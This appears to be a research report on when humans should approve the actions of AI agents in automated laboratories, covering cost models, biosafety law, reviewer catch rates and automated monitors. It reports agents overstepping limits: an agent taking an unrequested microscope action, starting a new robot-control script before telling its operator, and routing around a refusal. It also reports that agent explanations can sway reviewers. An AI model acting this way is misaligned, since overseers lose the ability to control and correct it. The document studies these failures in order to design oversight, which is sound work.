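Cameras can help detect hazards once work has begun. *Chemist Eye* (2026) describes a system that monitors a self-driving laboratory using a vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text. The system sounds warnings and messages the staff. On data from a laboratory with three mobile robots, it scored 88% at spotting possible hazards and 95% at making decisions. If the first figure is the share of hazards it detected, it missed about one in eight. Such monitoring would be a useful addition to screening, but would not justify starting an experiment that nobody has screened.

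### El Agente Seguro

A specialised agent could do some of this review and supply the chemical-safety assessment that the Toronto software lacks. Six of the eight members of the Toronto team also worked on El Agente Seguro ("the safe agent"). *La Agente Óptima* (2026), a paper on self-driving laboratories, cites El Agente Seguro as a June 2026 preprint by Kang, Leong and colleagues, subtitled "An agent for chemical safety".

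The most important test result for a safety agent is the share of dangerous requests it lets through. The share of safe requests it stops also matters, because dangerous requests are probably rare. If 10 of a laboratory's 10,000 requests were dangerous, an agent that caught 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest would stop 9 dangerous requests, miss one, and stop about 200 safe ones. Only about one flag in 23 would be correct. Refusing every flagged request would frustrate many chemists, so most flags should lead to a review by a person who knows the subject.

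Current models probably should not make the final decision alone. *LABSHIELD* (2026), a benchmark of safety reasoning in laboratories, found that models still had significant difficulty interpreting complex laboratory risks, and its developers want to improve models' recognition of subtle hazards. It would be sensible to let a safety agent refuse a plan or send it to a person, but not overrule a fixed rule or a human refusal. Its mistakes would then mostly cause delays, provided that people didn't relax their own checks because the agent was there.

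Turner recommends testing the complete system, with agents that can act as well as write text. The test should measure whether screening detects and correctly classifies risky or prohibited experiments before they run. A laboratory can do this safely by disconnecting the instruments and using harmless stand-ins that the software treats as prohibited.

### Biosafety committees and the law

Many institutions already have a committee that reviews biological experiments before they start. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health requires one, called an institutional biosafety committee, under its guidelines for research with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA. Under the 2024 edition, the committee must have at least five members, including two with no other connection to the institution. Some experiments need the committee's approval before they begin, others only require notifying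 the committee when they begin, and some are exempt. Most of AutoDNA's work with short strands outside cells would probably be exempt.

The NIH guidelines cover research conducted at or sponsored by an institution that receives NIH support for this kind of work. A university with such support must still follow them when it sends an experiment to a distant laboratory. But the guidelines may not cover a privately funded company that hires a private cloud laboratory, unless another rule or a contract requires the company to follow them. A cloud laboratory can close this gap by requiring committee review for every customer.

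For chemical work, the US workplace standard for laboratories requires employers to have a chemical hygiene plan that states which operations need their approval in advance. Human approval is then a legal requirement for those operations, which include heating the ethanol plate if the employer has listed unattended heating of flammable liquids. In Britain, 2014 regulations on the contained use of genetically modified organisms require a risk assessment before the work starts, with advice from a safety committee.

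These rules depend mainly on the material, the place and the institution, and none of them creates a separate category for experiments that an agent plans or that somebody orders remotely. This is mostly sensible, since a virus is equally dangerous whoever designed the experiment. It also means a laboratory can't avoid its duties by saying the agent chose the reagents.

Rules on DNA orders have been less settled. A 2024 US framework made federal research funding conditional on buying synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers. In May 2025, an executive order directed officials to revise or replace it, and NIH began its own review of biosafety policy that year. Laboratories should therefore check the current requirements instead of copying the 2024 texts into their software.

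The harder problem for a committee is keeping up with the agent. A committee usually reviews a project description, sometimes weeks before the work, while an agent may change the experiment several times in a night. In the AutoDNA preprint, Wu and colleagues report that the agents improved DNA synthesis by adding a surfactant and raising the concentration of cobalt chloride, a toxic salt. The change was probably minor at that scale, but nobody had defined the range of possible changes in advance, and the preprint presents this freedom as an advantage of the system.

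A committee can keep up with an agent if it approves limits that software can enforce, such as permitted organisms, sequences, reagents, maximum quantities and rooms. The agent may then change the recipe within those limits, and anything outside them goes back for review. The limits also need protection from informal edits. In Toronto, the interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so when the researcher wanted more injections, the limit was raised from 20 to 30 by editing the record directly. This did no harm for a few extra measurements, but editing a list of permitted organisms the same way would bypass the committee.

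## At which points should a person have to approve?

Approval costs money even when an experiment is harmless. Somebody has to read the request, and the robot may stand idle until they do. Asking a person is worthwhile when

chance of a bad action × chance that the reviewer catches it × loss avoided > cost of review + cost of delay

Take a 384-well plate that costs $3,000 to run, or about $8 a well. All the prices and rates in this example are invented. Suppose 5% of the plates an agent proposes are worthless, and a reviewer who spends 10 minutes on each plan catches 60% of those. If the reviewer's time costs $100 an hour, each review costs about $17 and saves on average

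0.05 × 0.60 × $3,000 = $90

The same 10 minutes spent on a single well would save about 24 cents. Reviewing all 384 wells one at a time would cost $6,400, more than twice the price of the plate.

The plate review has a net benefit of $73 after the reviewer is paid, before counting delay. If an idle robot costs $50 an hour, the review is worthwhile as long as the plate waits less than about an hour and a half. A reviewer can easily respond within that time at three in the afternoon. But a plan that is ready at six in the evening and waits until nine the next morning costs $750 in idle time, so for overnight work a person should approve something broader than a single plate before going home.

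Good automatic checks weaken the case for review, because fewer bad plates reach the reviewer. In the GPT-5 campaign at Ginkgo, where a schema had already rejected malformed designs, only two of 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. At that rate and the prices above, reviewing plates for such flaws would cost $17 a plate and save $7.50 on average. The reviewer might also notice badly chosen recipes, but those are harder to spot, and expecting to catch 60% of them would be optimistic.

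Few laboratories know what share of errors their reviewers catch. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, suggests putting known errors into the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers find.

### Late discovery and irreversible steps

Approval can prevent a loss much larger than the price of the step under review, because the loss includes all the work the laboratory builds on a mistake before somebody notices it. If a badly worded objective misdirects ten plates, the loss is $30,000. If the chance of such an error is 2% and a reviewer catches 60% of them, review saves $360 on average. The loss is much smaller when the software can detect the problem early. If a faulty stock would show up after three wells and the software would then stop the run, the loss is only $24, and approval beforehand saves 72 cents on average.

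Guides to agent design often treat irreversibility as a reason to ask a person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has an agent escalate a decision if

chance of success < a set threshold, or the action is irreversible, or the cost > the agent's spending limit

Its examples of irreversible actions are sending emails, deleting files and making purchases. In a wet laboratory this condition would apply to almost every action, because even 2 microlitres of enzyme cannot be recovered once added to a well. It would be more useful to ask whether the laboratory can replace what it has used. Spoiling a well of food dye is irreversible but matters little. If the well holds the last of a patient's biopsy, and another sample would cost $5,000 to obtain, the value of a review rises from 24 cents to $150. The condition about the chance of success is also unreliable if the estimate comes from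 the agent, since models can be overconfident. The spending limit is the easiest of the three to enforce, because fixed software can add up the costs.

Comparing the cost of a review with its expected savings is a poor guide for injuries and fires, because hardly anyone can tell a 1 in 10,000 chance from a 1 in a million chance. If the risk is a $2 million fire, the $17 review would save $120 on average at the first probability but only $1.20 at the second. A laboratory does better to make hazard review a fixed requirement, as the law already does for some work, than to recalculate its value for each experiment.

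Mistakes can also feed into one another when nobody reviews the steps in between. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this. Let a be the share of actions the agent takes without review, c the cost of one review, h the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β the strength with which unreviewed errors spread. The average cost per action is then

(1 − a) × c + a × h × (1 + βa)

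When h is smaller than c, this is lowest at

a = (c − h) ÷ (2βh)

or at full autonomy if the answer exceeds 1. In the book's example, the harm from an action is a third of the cost of reviewing it and the best share is 0.78, so people should review about a fifth of actions.

However, the gain from doing so is tiny. The example implies a β of about 1.3, and at that value reviewing a fifth of actions costs 0.74c per action, compared with 0.76c for reviewing none. The formula treats all actions alike and assumes that reviewers catch every error. A laboratory can gain much more by choosing which actions to review, because a plate may be worth hundreds of times as much as a well.

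### One approval in Toronto

The Toronto campaign, which Liu and colleagues reported in November 2026, shows how much work a single approval can cover. The agent drafted the campaign limits from the researcher's message, and the software displayed them on a card with buttons to approve or deny. The card showed the candidate wells, the objective in the agent's wording, a budget of 20 injections and the measurement method. The software had already checked that the instrument could run the method, so the researcher did not have to review a plan that would fail immediately. If the researcher had pressed "Deny", the plan would have remained a draft for the agent to revise.

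A person only had to switch on the agent's permission to execute and approve the card. After that, each finished measurement triggered the agent, which analysed the result, recorded it and chose the next well without further sign-off.

The software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls, for these reasons:

| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The agent had repeated an identical call | 3 |
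| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| The researcher had not enabled execution | 1 |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |

Only one of these 12 refusals enforced a decision reserved for a person. The other 11 dealt with duplicates and traffic, which software handles faster than a person and at almost no cost. The agent never submitted an unapproved method or exceeded its budget.

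All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes, so there were none during most of the 8 hours and 27 minutes in which the researcher sent no messages. This is mildly reassuring about the agent, but it also means the run hardly tested the checks while the agent was unattended.

Approving each injection would have been poor value. An injection used a fraction of a microlitre of sample and perhaps 15 minutes of instrument time. At the invented rate of $50 an hour, a wasted injection costs $12.50, and reviewing each injection would save about 38 cents on average. If the researcher had been asleep during that long stretch, waiting for approval would also have stopped the work at the first of the 13 wells the agent submitted.

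The campaign produced usable data from 26 of the 28 wells. People filtered every sample into a new plate by hand, so reviewing the agent's plans more closely would probably not have saved the other two.

The weak point was the direct edit that bypassed the approval path and raised the budget from 20 injections to 30, although the campaign used exactly 20. The researcher later asked for the two failed wells to be run again. The agent resubmitted one, but the software rejected it because somebody was operating the instrument directly.

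If a laboratory has no quick way to amend its limits, its staff learn to bypass them. The researcher could approve a change in perhaps a minute if the same card showed the old and new budgets side by side.

The budget also did not cover all of the agent's injections. Of the 31 it submitted, 11 were single injections submitted before the campaign began, and these did not count towards the limit. A laboratory that wants to cap how much an agent uses should count everything the agent runs, including preliminary work.

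Liu and colleagues tested neither the emergency stop nor a campaign in which a preset warning sign pauses the work until a person decides whether to resume. Both tests would be cheap, since a team could run them on wells of plain solvent.

### A technician beside the robot

The Toronto card showed what the agent could request, but not whether the right samples were in the tray. *La Agente Óptima* describes a stricter check for a robot that runs reactions in a stream of liquid. An agent operated this robot over the internet and could not see whether the vial in holder A1 was full. The local software therefore required a named technician to certify the deck, the surface that holds the vials, before any chemistry could start.

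The agent first fills in a form that lists the chemicals, the stock solutions and where each vial should go. Before interrupting the technician, software rejects any form that names a nonexistent holder, puts two vials in one position or gives a chemical registry number with a wrong digit. If the form passes, a window opens on the robot's own computer, which nobody can reach over the network. The technician logs in with a name and PIN, compares the list with the vials in the machine, and corrects the list wherever they differ. The technician can also cancel, which leaves everything as it was.

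The robot's software also starts in a dry-run mode, in which it only simulates experiments. Somebody has to change a setting before it can use the hardware, so forgetting the setting wastes a simulation, when it could otherwise have wasted a real reaction.

Physical setup is a good place for human approval because the technician has information that the agent and its software lack, and one check can protect many experiments. The agent used the robot to improve a light-driven reaction over five days and obtained 23 valid results. Two swapped vials could have spoiled most of them. The check is less likely to catch a bottle filled with the wrong solution, because the label and position would still look right.

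The agent's campaign raised the yield from 30% among the starting experiments to 59%. A campaign directed by people on the same robot reached 71%, but it took 50 experiments, and the agent's campaign cost 13% less. The operator still sent the agent 69 messages in those five days, or three for every valid result.

### What the approver could not see

Some of those messages show how a person can approve a request and miss the important detail. Before the first real run, the operator asked the agent for a preview of its request to show to a colleague in the laboratory. The preview listed the reaction conditions and many settings for the nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) instrument that would measure the yield. It did not include the NMR protocol, so the robot would use its default, which was not the fluorine-detecting protocol the reaction needed.

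When the operator later asked which analysis would run, the agent mentioned the default and suggested confirming it after the first result. The first run failed because the instrument rejected the acquisition time of 1.64 seconds. The agent stopped the campaign and changed the time to 1.6 seconds, which the error message had listed as valid. The operator worked out that the protocol was wrong and the original time was right, and told the agent to restore 1.64 seconds.

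The colleague could have caught the mistake before the run if the preview had shown every value the robot would use, including defaults. An approval screen should therefore display the request after software has added any missing values. The incident is also a reason to have a person check a repair before a restart, because the instrument accepted the agent's first fix even though it didn't address the cause.

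The robot's rules for restarting are sensible. After most faults, such as a dropped connection, it restarts by itself. It waits for a person if the fault will recur, as with an impossible recipe, or if the same fault happens twice in a row. Restarting the server does not reset the count. A similar rule at Genentech would probably have led the system to call somebody after the protein solution caused its second error, before further retries made more foam. For a step that touches the sample, a person may need to approve even the first retry.

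In another run, the operator had to decide what to do with a doubtful measurement. The robot's analysis software marked the 17th measurement as failed, although it had calculated a yield of about 25%. The agent paused and offered the operator three options: discard the result, accept it if an NMR expert vouched for it, or repeat the experiment. The operator chose to repeat it under the same conditions, and the new measurement passed the analysis with a yield of 48.5%, the best so far. If the agent had accepted the failed measurement, it would have given the optimiser a yield of about 25% for those conditions.

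The operator made a good decision, but a rule such as "repeat once whenever the analysis fails" would have led to the same decision without a wait. It would also have avoided the risk that people repeat only the disappointing results.

A second campaign in *La Agente Óptima* shows that asking for approval more often does not guarantee better oversight. The agent was looking for a mixture of ethanol and detergent whose droplets would meet a surface at an angle of 65 degrees. The operator approved the work in small steps, but the agent's script recorded every failed measurement as 180 degrees, the worst possible score. One proposed mixture contained 60% ethanol, which the robot could not prepare, so the script recorded 180 degrees for it. The optimiser's next eight suggestions all contained less than 20% ethanol, although the best mixture turned out to contain 50%.

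The agent eventually found this fault in its own script and proposed treating failures as missing data. The operator approved the change, but had already given several approvals before the agent found the fault. Asking at the start what score a failed measurement gets would have been more useful than all of those earlier approvals.

### Who should approve what

The table applies the cost test to eight points in a campaign. A laboratory with cheap samples and quick experiments could reasonably require approval less often.

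| Point | When to ask a person | Who decides | What they must see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective and budget | Once per campaign | The scientist who will use the result | The exact objective, permitted materials and methods, total cost, and how failures are scored |
| Hazard review | Before the campaign, and again if materials, amounts or rooms leave the approved range | A safety specialist or committee | Substances, quantities, temperatures, equipment, waste and possible misuse |
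| Physical setup | Whenever somebody loads or rearranges the machine | A technician standing at it | The requested layout next to the real one |
| Release of a batch | If it is expensive, uses scarce material or differs from earlier batches | A scientist who knows the assay | The decision record, the controls, every setting including defaults, and changes since the last batch |
| Amendments | Whenever a limit becomes looser | Whoever approved the original limit | The old and new limits, the reason, and any results already known |
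| Restart after a fault | If the fault is unexplained, repeated or has affected a sample | A technician, with a scientist if the sample matters | The error, a picture of the deck, what the robot has already dispensed, and the proposed fix |
| Exclusion of data | If no rule made beforehand covers the case | A scientist who does not know which condition the well held | The raw signal and the reason for doubt |
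| Final claim | Always | The scientist who signs it | The prediction, all the results including excluded ones, and the retest |

The objective and the final claim are the clearest cases for requiring a person's approval. Both come up rarely, so reviewing them takes little effort, and a mistake in either can go unnoticed for months. The A-Lab team, for example, published its correction more than two years after the original paper. Similarly, Le Cong, a Stanford researcher who co-founded a company that makes AI for laboratories, told Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News that people should frame objectives, set constraints, govern risks and interpret results, while AI handles the execution.

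Cong also recommends adding a sentence to the agent's instructions: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." The principle is sound, but the agent can ignore the instruction. GPT-4o moved a microscope's tip when its instructions called only for changing the cantilever. Software that blocks any command missing from the approved protocol would enforce Cong's rule far more reliably.

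A person can sometimes review an action after the agent has taken it, instead of approving it first. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, where review means that a person inspects the result before the work goes further. Review suits decisions to exclude data, because a person can restore a well the day after the agent marks it as doubtful. This works only if the agent has not already used the altered data to choose the next plate. Review does not suit the release of a batch, because the reagents have been used by then.

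Batch release is the hardest row to settle in general because the answer depends heavily on price and on how good the automatic checks are. One reasonable approach is to let software release routine batches and involve a person when spending passes a limit. *LoopTitan* (2026), a machine-learning project, used this approach in its computer experiments. Before each launch, it added up the computing time used so far, including that of failed runs, and asked the researchers only if the launch would exceed the budget. The agents also had to stop at any departure from the approved specification. The project logged 482 runs in 36 days, so approving every run would have required about 13 decisions a day.

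### Approving every plan or approving limits

Tobias and Wahab argued in 2025 for much closer control. They want the people responsible for an experiment to approve all experimental plans and executable code, and laboratories to prevent any change after approval. The review should cover the hazards of the materials, the identity of biological strains and sequences, and how the laboratory would contain a spill, shut down safely, and handle and dispose of everything. They ask developers to make review easier with visual symbols and short plain-language summaries. A supervisor should also be able to stop a run.

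Their strongest reason is accountability. If people have approved every plan, somebody always knows what the machines are doing and is responsible for it. Tobias and Wahab also think the public is not ready to leave safety to AI alone. They point out that small quantities limit most chemical accidents but may not limit a biological one, because organisms multiply. Some of the mistakes above also support their view. For example, the score of 180 degrees was in the code, where a careful reader could have found it.

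The drawback of this rule is that the agent can no longer adapt without waiting. In Toronto, every measurement could change the choice of the next well, so a strict version would have required a new approval each time. *La Agente Óptima* cites a catalysis campaign in which human reasoning took 34.7 person-hours over 160 experiments, or 13 minutes each. An agent needed about an hour in total and ran experiments twice as fast. At $100 an hour, the human time comes to $22 per experiment, which is more than the price of an $8 well but far less than that of a $3,000 plate. In the same campaign, however, the language model made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught, and a team of experts found a catalyst that was more active on average than the ones from two runs of the model.

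Approving limits avoids the wait but misses mistakes that stay inside the limits, such as a plate full of one useless recipe. The limits also have to deal with requests that nobody anticipated. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a simple method in which software blocks actions on a forbidden list, allows those on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. In a laboratory, it might block mixing bleach with acid, allow the measurement of an approved well, and require approval for a reagent that no earlier experiment had used. A dangerous action listed as low-risk by mistake would go ahead without review. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) adds that the software can request a review when it detects unusual behaviour or rising costs, even if each action is allowed.

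The two approaches can be combined if a person reviews the code but not each experiment it chooses. In the campaigns described in *La Agente Óptima*, the agent wrote a program that used a Bayesian optimiser to choose one experiment after another. A person could read such a program once and approve limits on what it may choose. The program would stay fixed while the experiments changed with the results. This would meet Tobias and Wahab's demand about code without requiring a person to approve every reaction beforehand.

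It would work only if changes to the program also needed approval. In the five-day campaign, the optimiser once took too long to respond and the program stopped safely. The agent wrote a new script to continue from the 18 results it had, started it, and told the operator afterwards. The script had sensible precautions, such as a check that prevented it from starting if the number of results was wrong. But it was new code controlling a real robot, and Tobias and Wahab's rule would have required somebody to read it first. Reading only the changed lines would have taken a few minutes.

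For dangerous materials and irreplaceable samples, having people approve every plan is worth its cost. For cheap measurements on a plate that people have already checked, having them approve limits is better, as in Toronto. For work between these extremes, a laboratory can start by reviewing every batch and counting how often the reviewer rightly stops one. This count reflects both the chance of a bad plate and the chance of catching it, so the laboratory doesn't have to estimate the two separately. If a plate costs $3,000 and a review costs $17, the break-even rate is about one justified stop in 180 plates. The laboratory would need about 540 consecutive reviews without a justified stop to be 95% confident that the true rate was below break-even.

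## When does human approval fail or cost more than it prevents?

The case against human approval rests largely on the possibility that reviewers stop reading the plans they approve. This is hard to detect from a low rejection rate, because a reviewer may also reject few plans when the plans are good. An approval step that passes everything delays the work without making anyone safer, and it can do harm if colleagues check less carefully because somebody has signed. Most measurements of these effects come from software and office tasks. No published study appears to have planted errors in an agent's laboratory plans and counted how many the approver caught.

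### How often do people catch a bad request?

The largest measurement comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which used to ask users before it ran most commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone proves little. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one request showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

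Catch rates like these would change the result of the cost test. In the earlier example of a $3,000 plate, each review cost $17 and saved $90 if the reviewer caught 60% of bad plans. A reviewer who caught 13.6% would save about $20, and one who caught 5% would save $7.50, less than the review costs.

Laboratory reviewers may well do better than the testers, who were working in a practice environment and had nothing of their own to lose. A scientist usually cares about the samples. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces most of these requests. Its users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Some of those rejections were surely matters of taste, but people seem to engage more with a whole plan than with a single command, and releasing a batch is more like approving a plan.

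People can approve actions that go beyond an agent's task even when they aren't tired. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond its task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these seven. Excluding a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many approved and which was arguably helpful, the rate was 32%. The decisions took about two and a half minutes in total, so people had little time to get tired. The extra actions probably looked useful, as an extra washing step might in a lab protocol.

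Reviewers may also lack the expertise to catch mistakes. In tests that ask people to find or fix a mistake in a biology protocol, experts scored 79% on the multiple-choice ProtocolQA, and graduate students scored 38% on BioLP-bench. Both groups knew there was a mistake, but an approver doesn't know whether there is one. People also disagree about what counts as risky. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which concerns software agents, reports that reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions reached an agreement score of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

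A second model can sometimes review better than a person. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of the 116 that it missed. Adding the human check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the automatic reviewer did less well on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, missing 17% of them. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

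### Requests that hide the problem

An attentive expert can still approve a mistake if the request doesn't show it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and computer files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

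*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. For example, an agent might ask to empty a plate into waste bottle B. That looks routine unless the reviewer knows that the plate contains bleach and that the bottle received acid an hour earlier. The reviewer needs to be told that the action will mix bleach with acid, and a digital twin could provide that warning. The agent's own summary is less dependable because the agent may have overlooked the acid.

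An agent's fluent explanation can make a reviewer's judgment worse. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations from what its automatic reviewer reads, so that Claude cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. When Anthropic restored the explanations and the results of earlier commands, the reviewer did worse on cases where Claude had overstepped. That reviewer was a model, not a person, but a laboratory could easily take a similar precaution. The approval screen could show the action and its predicted effects first, and the agent's argument only after the reviewer has recorded an opinion.

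### When waiting ruins the sample

There seems to be no well-documented case of a laboratory agent losing a sample while it waited for approval, so this example is hypothetical. An agent is growing bacteria that will make an enzyme. When the culture reaches a certain density, somebody has to add a chemical that switches on production. The approved plan schedules this for 6 a.m., when a technician arrives, but the bacteria grow faster than expected and reach that density at 2 a.m. The agent asks to add the chemical immediately, and nobody answers.

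The bacteria double every 30 minutes. If they kept up that pace, the culture would be eight times too dense by 3.30 a.m., and it would probably run short of food well before 6 a.m. Suppose the culture is worth $2,000, the agent's request has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a reviewer would catch 60% of wrong requests. Approval then prevents an average loss of

0.05 × 0.60 × $2,000 = $60

but waiting for it can cost the whole $2,000. Phoning somebody at 2 a.m. would shorten the wait, though a person who has just woken up is unlikely to be a careful reviewer.

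People can avoid much of this loss by agreeing on a safe default that the system carries out if nobody replies in time. Here, fixed software could cool the culture to 4°C, which nearly stops growth, and leave the decision for the morning. The cells might make less enzyme after the cold, but the laboratory would probably save most of the batch. Better still, when setting up the experiment, the scientist could approve adding the chemical once the culture reaches the target density, at any time that night, instead of at a clock time that was only a guess at when this would happen.

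*Risks of AI Scientists* proposes a similar arrangement. Urgent safety decisions would use actions that people have validated beforehand, while decisions with longer-term consequences would get a slower, more thorough assessment. It acknowledges that the slower assessment could limit work that needs an immediate response.

Stopping everything is not always a safe default. Suppose a robot is dripping a reagent into a reaction that gives off heat. Stopping the drip is sensible, but also stopping the stirrer and the cooling could let heat build up in the flask. A chemist therefore has to choose the default for each reaction, and somebody has to test it. The default should also work when the agent has crashed or the network is down.

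Some samples, such as fresh tissue, have no safe default because they may deteriorate whatever the machine does. The laboratory can start the work early enough for the critical step to fall in the daytime, or pay somebody to stay. If it can do neither, letting the agent act within narrow limits may be better than losing the sample, even if the agent is only moderately reliable.

### Letting autonomy grow with evidence

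Another way to deal with bad approvals is to stop asking for them once an agent has earned some trust. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to scientific computing, where agents write and repair series of calculations that run on shared computers. The system has three levels of autonomy. At "assist", the agent only answers questions and proposes changes. At "approve", it makes changes itself but must ask before making riskier ones, and at "autopilot" it never asks.

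Under the default setting, "approve", the agent can freely read records and edit files in the user's own project, but it needs permission to write elsewhere or submit a job to the shared computers. Thareja and colleagues' rule for going further is "Autonomy must follow evidence." Before they let the agent take a class of actions without approval, such as resubmitting a job after a repair, they want evidence that it does so reliably without human correction. The software collects this evidence by recording each failed job, whether the user asked the agent for help, and how the next attempt ended. It then asks the user whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem.

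This design is sensible because it involves judging each class of actions separately and measuring whether repairs work. But it is still only a plan. Thareja and colleagues had no feedback data when they wrote the paper, and they have not moved any class of actions to autopilot.

In *ALPHALAB*, Hogan, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave their agents much more autonomy, letting them run campaigns of up to 50 computing experiments without people. They estimate that about one campaign in five would have benefited from somebody redirecting it, and suggest a brief human check every 15 to 20 experiments. They based that interval on their experience and did not compare it with others.

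A person who checks an agent's scores during a campaign could catch wasted experiments. In a traffic-forecasting campaign, Claude Opus 4.6 used 14 of its 50 experiments to try ways of correcting its forecasts, none of which helped much. In another campaign, the small model GPT-5.1-mini ran 33 experiments with a broken score and identified the problem only after using up its budget. A person who looked at the scores after 15 experiments could have prevented more than half of those 33 experiments.

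A wet laboratory would have to adapt the interval of 15 experiments. Fifteen experiments may take up only a small part of one plate, so it makes more sense to check between rounds, after the results are in and before the next batch starts. For slow experiments done one at a time, the interval could be far too long. With a crop that takes 180 days to grow, 15 experiments would run for more than seven years without a check.

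### What 100 clean runs prove

Suppose an agent has completed 100 runs without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be well above zero, because a moderately unreliable agent can have a lucky streak. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that the record leaves open at 95% confidence is the one that solves

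(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p is approximately 3 ÷ n, or about 3% for n = 100. The table also gives the average loss per run at rate p, for a wasted $12.50 injection and a ruined $3,000 plate.

| Clean runs | Failure rate still possible | Loss per injection | Loss per plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | $6.59 | $1,581 |
| 20 | 14% | $1.74 | $417 |
| 100 | 3.0% | $0.37 | $89 |
| 300 | 1.0% | $0.12 | $30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $0.01 | $3 |

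A laboratory could reasonably stop approving individual injections after 100 clean ones, since even the worst case would cost little. After 100 clean plates, it might still want to review each new plate, at $17 per review. If a failure could cause a serious fire, even 3,000 clean runs would be weak reassurance, because the true failure rate could still be one in 1,000.

The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed every failure, which is doubtful because failures can be silent. It assumes that the runs are independent too, but 100 wells on four plates, all following four decisions by the agent, are closer to four runs than to 100.

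Human approval can also make an agent's record misleading. If 100 experiments run without problems after a reviewer corrected ten of the agent's plans, the result reflects the work of both the agent and the reviewer. The laboratory should count those ten corrections as failures when it considers removing the reviewer. Even a long series of approvals is weak evidence that the agent is reliable. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which concerns software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. If the laboratory counts such approvals as successes, careless reviewing will make the agent look ready for more autonomy.

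An agent's record may also stop applying when the model or the task changes. In one campaign that Hogan and colleagues describe, 17 of GPT-5.2's 45 experiments produced no valid result, compared with one of Opus 4.6's 37 on the same task. GPT-5.2 failed in fewer than 5% of its traffic-forecasting experiments but 55% of those on electricity data, largely because software libraries had changed. A new assay could cause a similar jump in failures, for instance if an agent that has learned to pipette water now has to handle a protein solution that foams.

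A laboratory does not have to discard all of its old record when the model, the driver or the assay changes. It can keep a set of test runs with dye and cheap reagents, including some deliberate faults, and repeat them after each change. The agent goes back to asking for approval until the new version passes. But if a provider replaces its model every two months and a laboratory runs ten plates a week, each version will complete only about 90 plates. The laboratory may never collect enough clean runs to justify releasing expensive plates without human approval.

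### Putting safeguards before autonomy

The table helps to explain why some researchers want safeguards first. Nobody can run a hazardous reaction 3,000 times to find out whether an agent causes an accident once in 1,000 attempts. *Risks of AI Scientists* argues that developers must therefore put risk control ahead of autonomy. It recommends closer expert supervision until safety measures mature, with autonomous work only in lower-risk settings that people have tested thoroughly. It also suggests that a committee of experts could approve each request that involves a critical tool.

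The evidence about tired reviewers does not refute this position. Its supporters can reply that a reviewer who misses dangerous requests needs better working conditions and backup from fixed software, and that removing the reviewer does nothing about the danger. They can also accept delays, even ones that cost money by ruining a culture, because a mistake with a pathogen could hurt people who never agreed to the experiment.

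But the reply is weaker for inexpensive, well-understood work. A committee that had to approve every use of a pipette would soon approve requests without checking them, as other reviewers do. *Risks of AI Scientists* partly recognises this, since it would let an agent start with restricted, lower-risk tasks and gain wider scope as it meets safety measures. PegasusAI Studio has a similar rule. Neither proposal specifies how many successes are enough, and the number should depend on how much harm a failure would do. The main disagreement is about severe, rare accidents, where a clean record is almost no evidence of safety.

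### Fewer and better approvals

One way to reduce fatigue is to ask for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* treats human attention as limited, so a reviewer who gets five important requests may prevent more harm than one who gets 300 routine ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes similar proposals to send people only the actions that are uncertain or have a high impact. It also cites evidence that experienced users of agents approve more actions automatically but interrupt more often. Combining automatic approval with interruption is a reasonable way to supervise software, but it works less well at the bench, where the pipette has often already dispensed the liquid by the time someone interrupts.

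Asking people for approval less often does not by itself improve their oversight. One group in Yan's experiment set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. Requests fell from 18 to about 11 per person, but the group blocked only 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% in the group that decided on everything. The participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when asked, they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions. Laboratories would probably do better to decide as much as possible in advance. For example, the rule "never use more than 50 microlitres of the patient sample" protects the sample better than a rule to ask first.

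A refusal should also stop the agent from doing the same thing another way. A practitioner quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* said that after they refused several requests, the agent carried on by another route. If a scientist refuses to let an agent heat a sample, the software should block every heater, not just the one named in the request.

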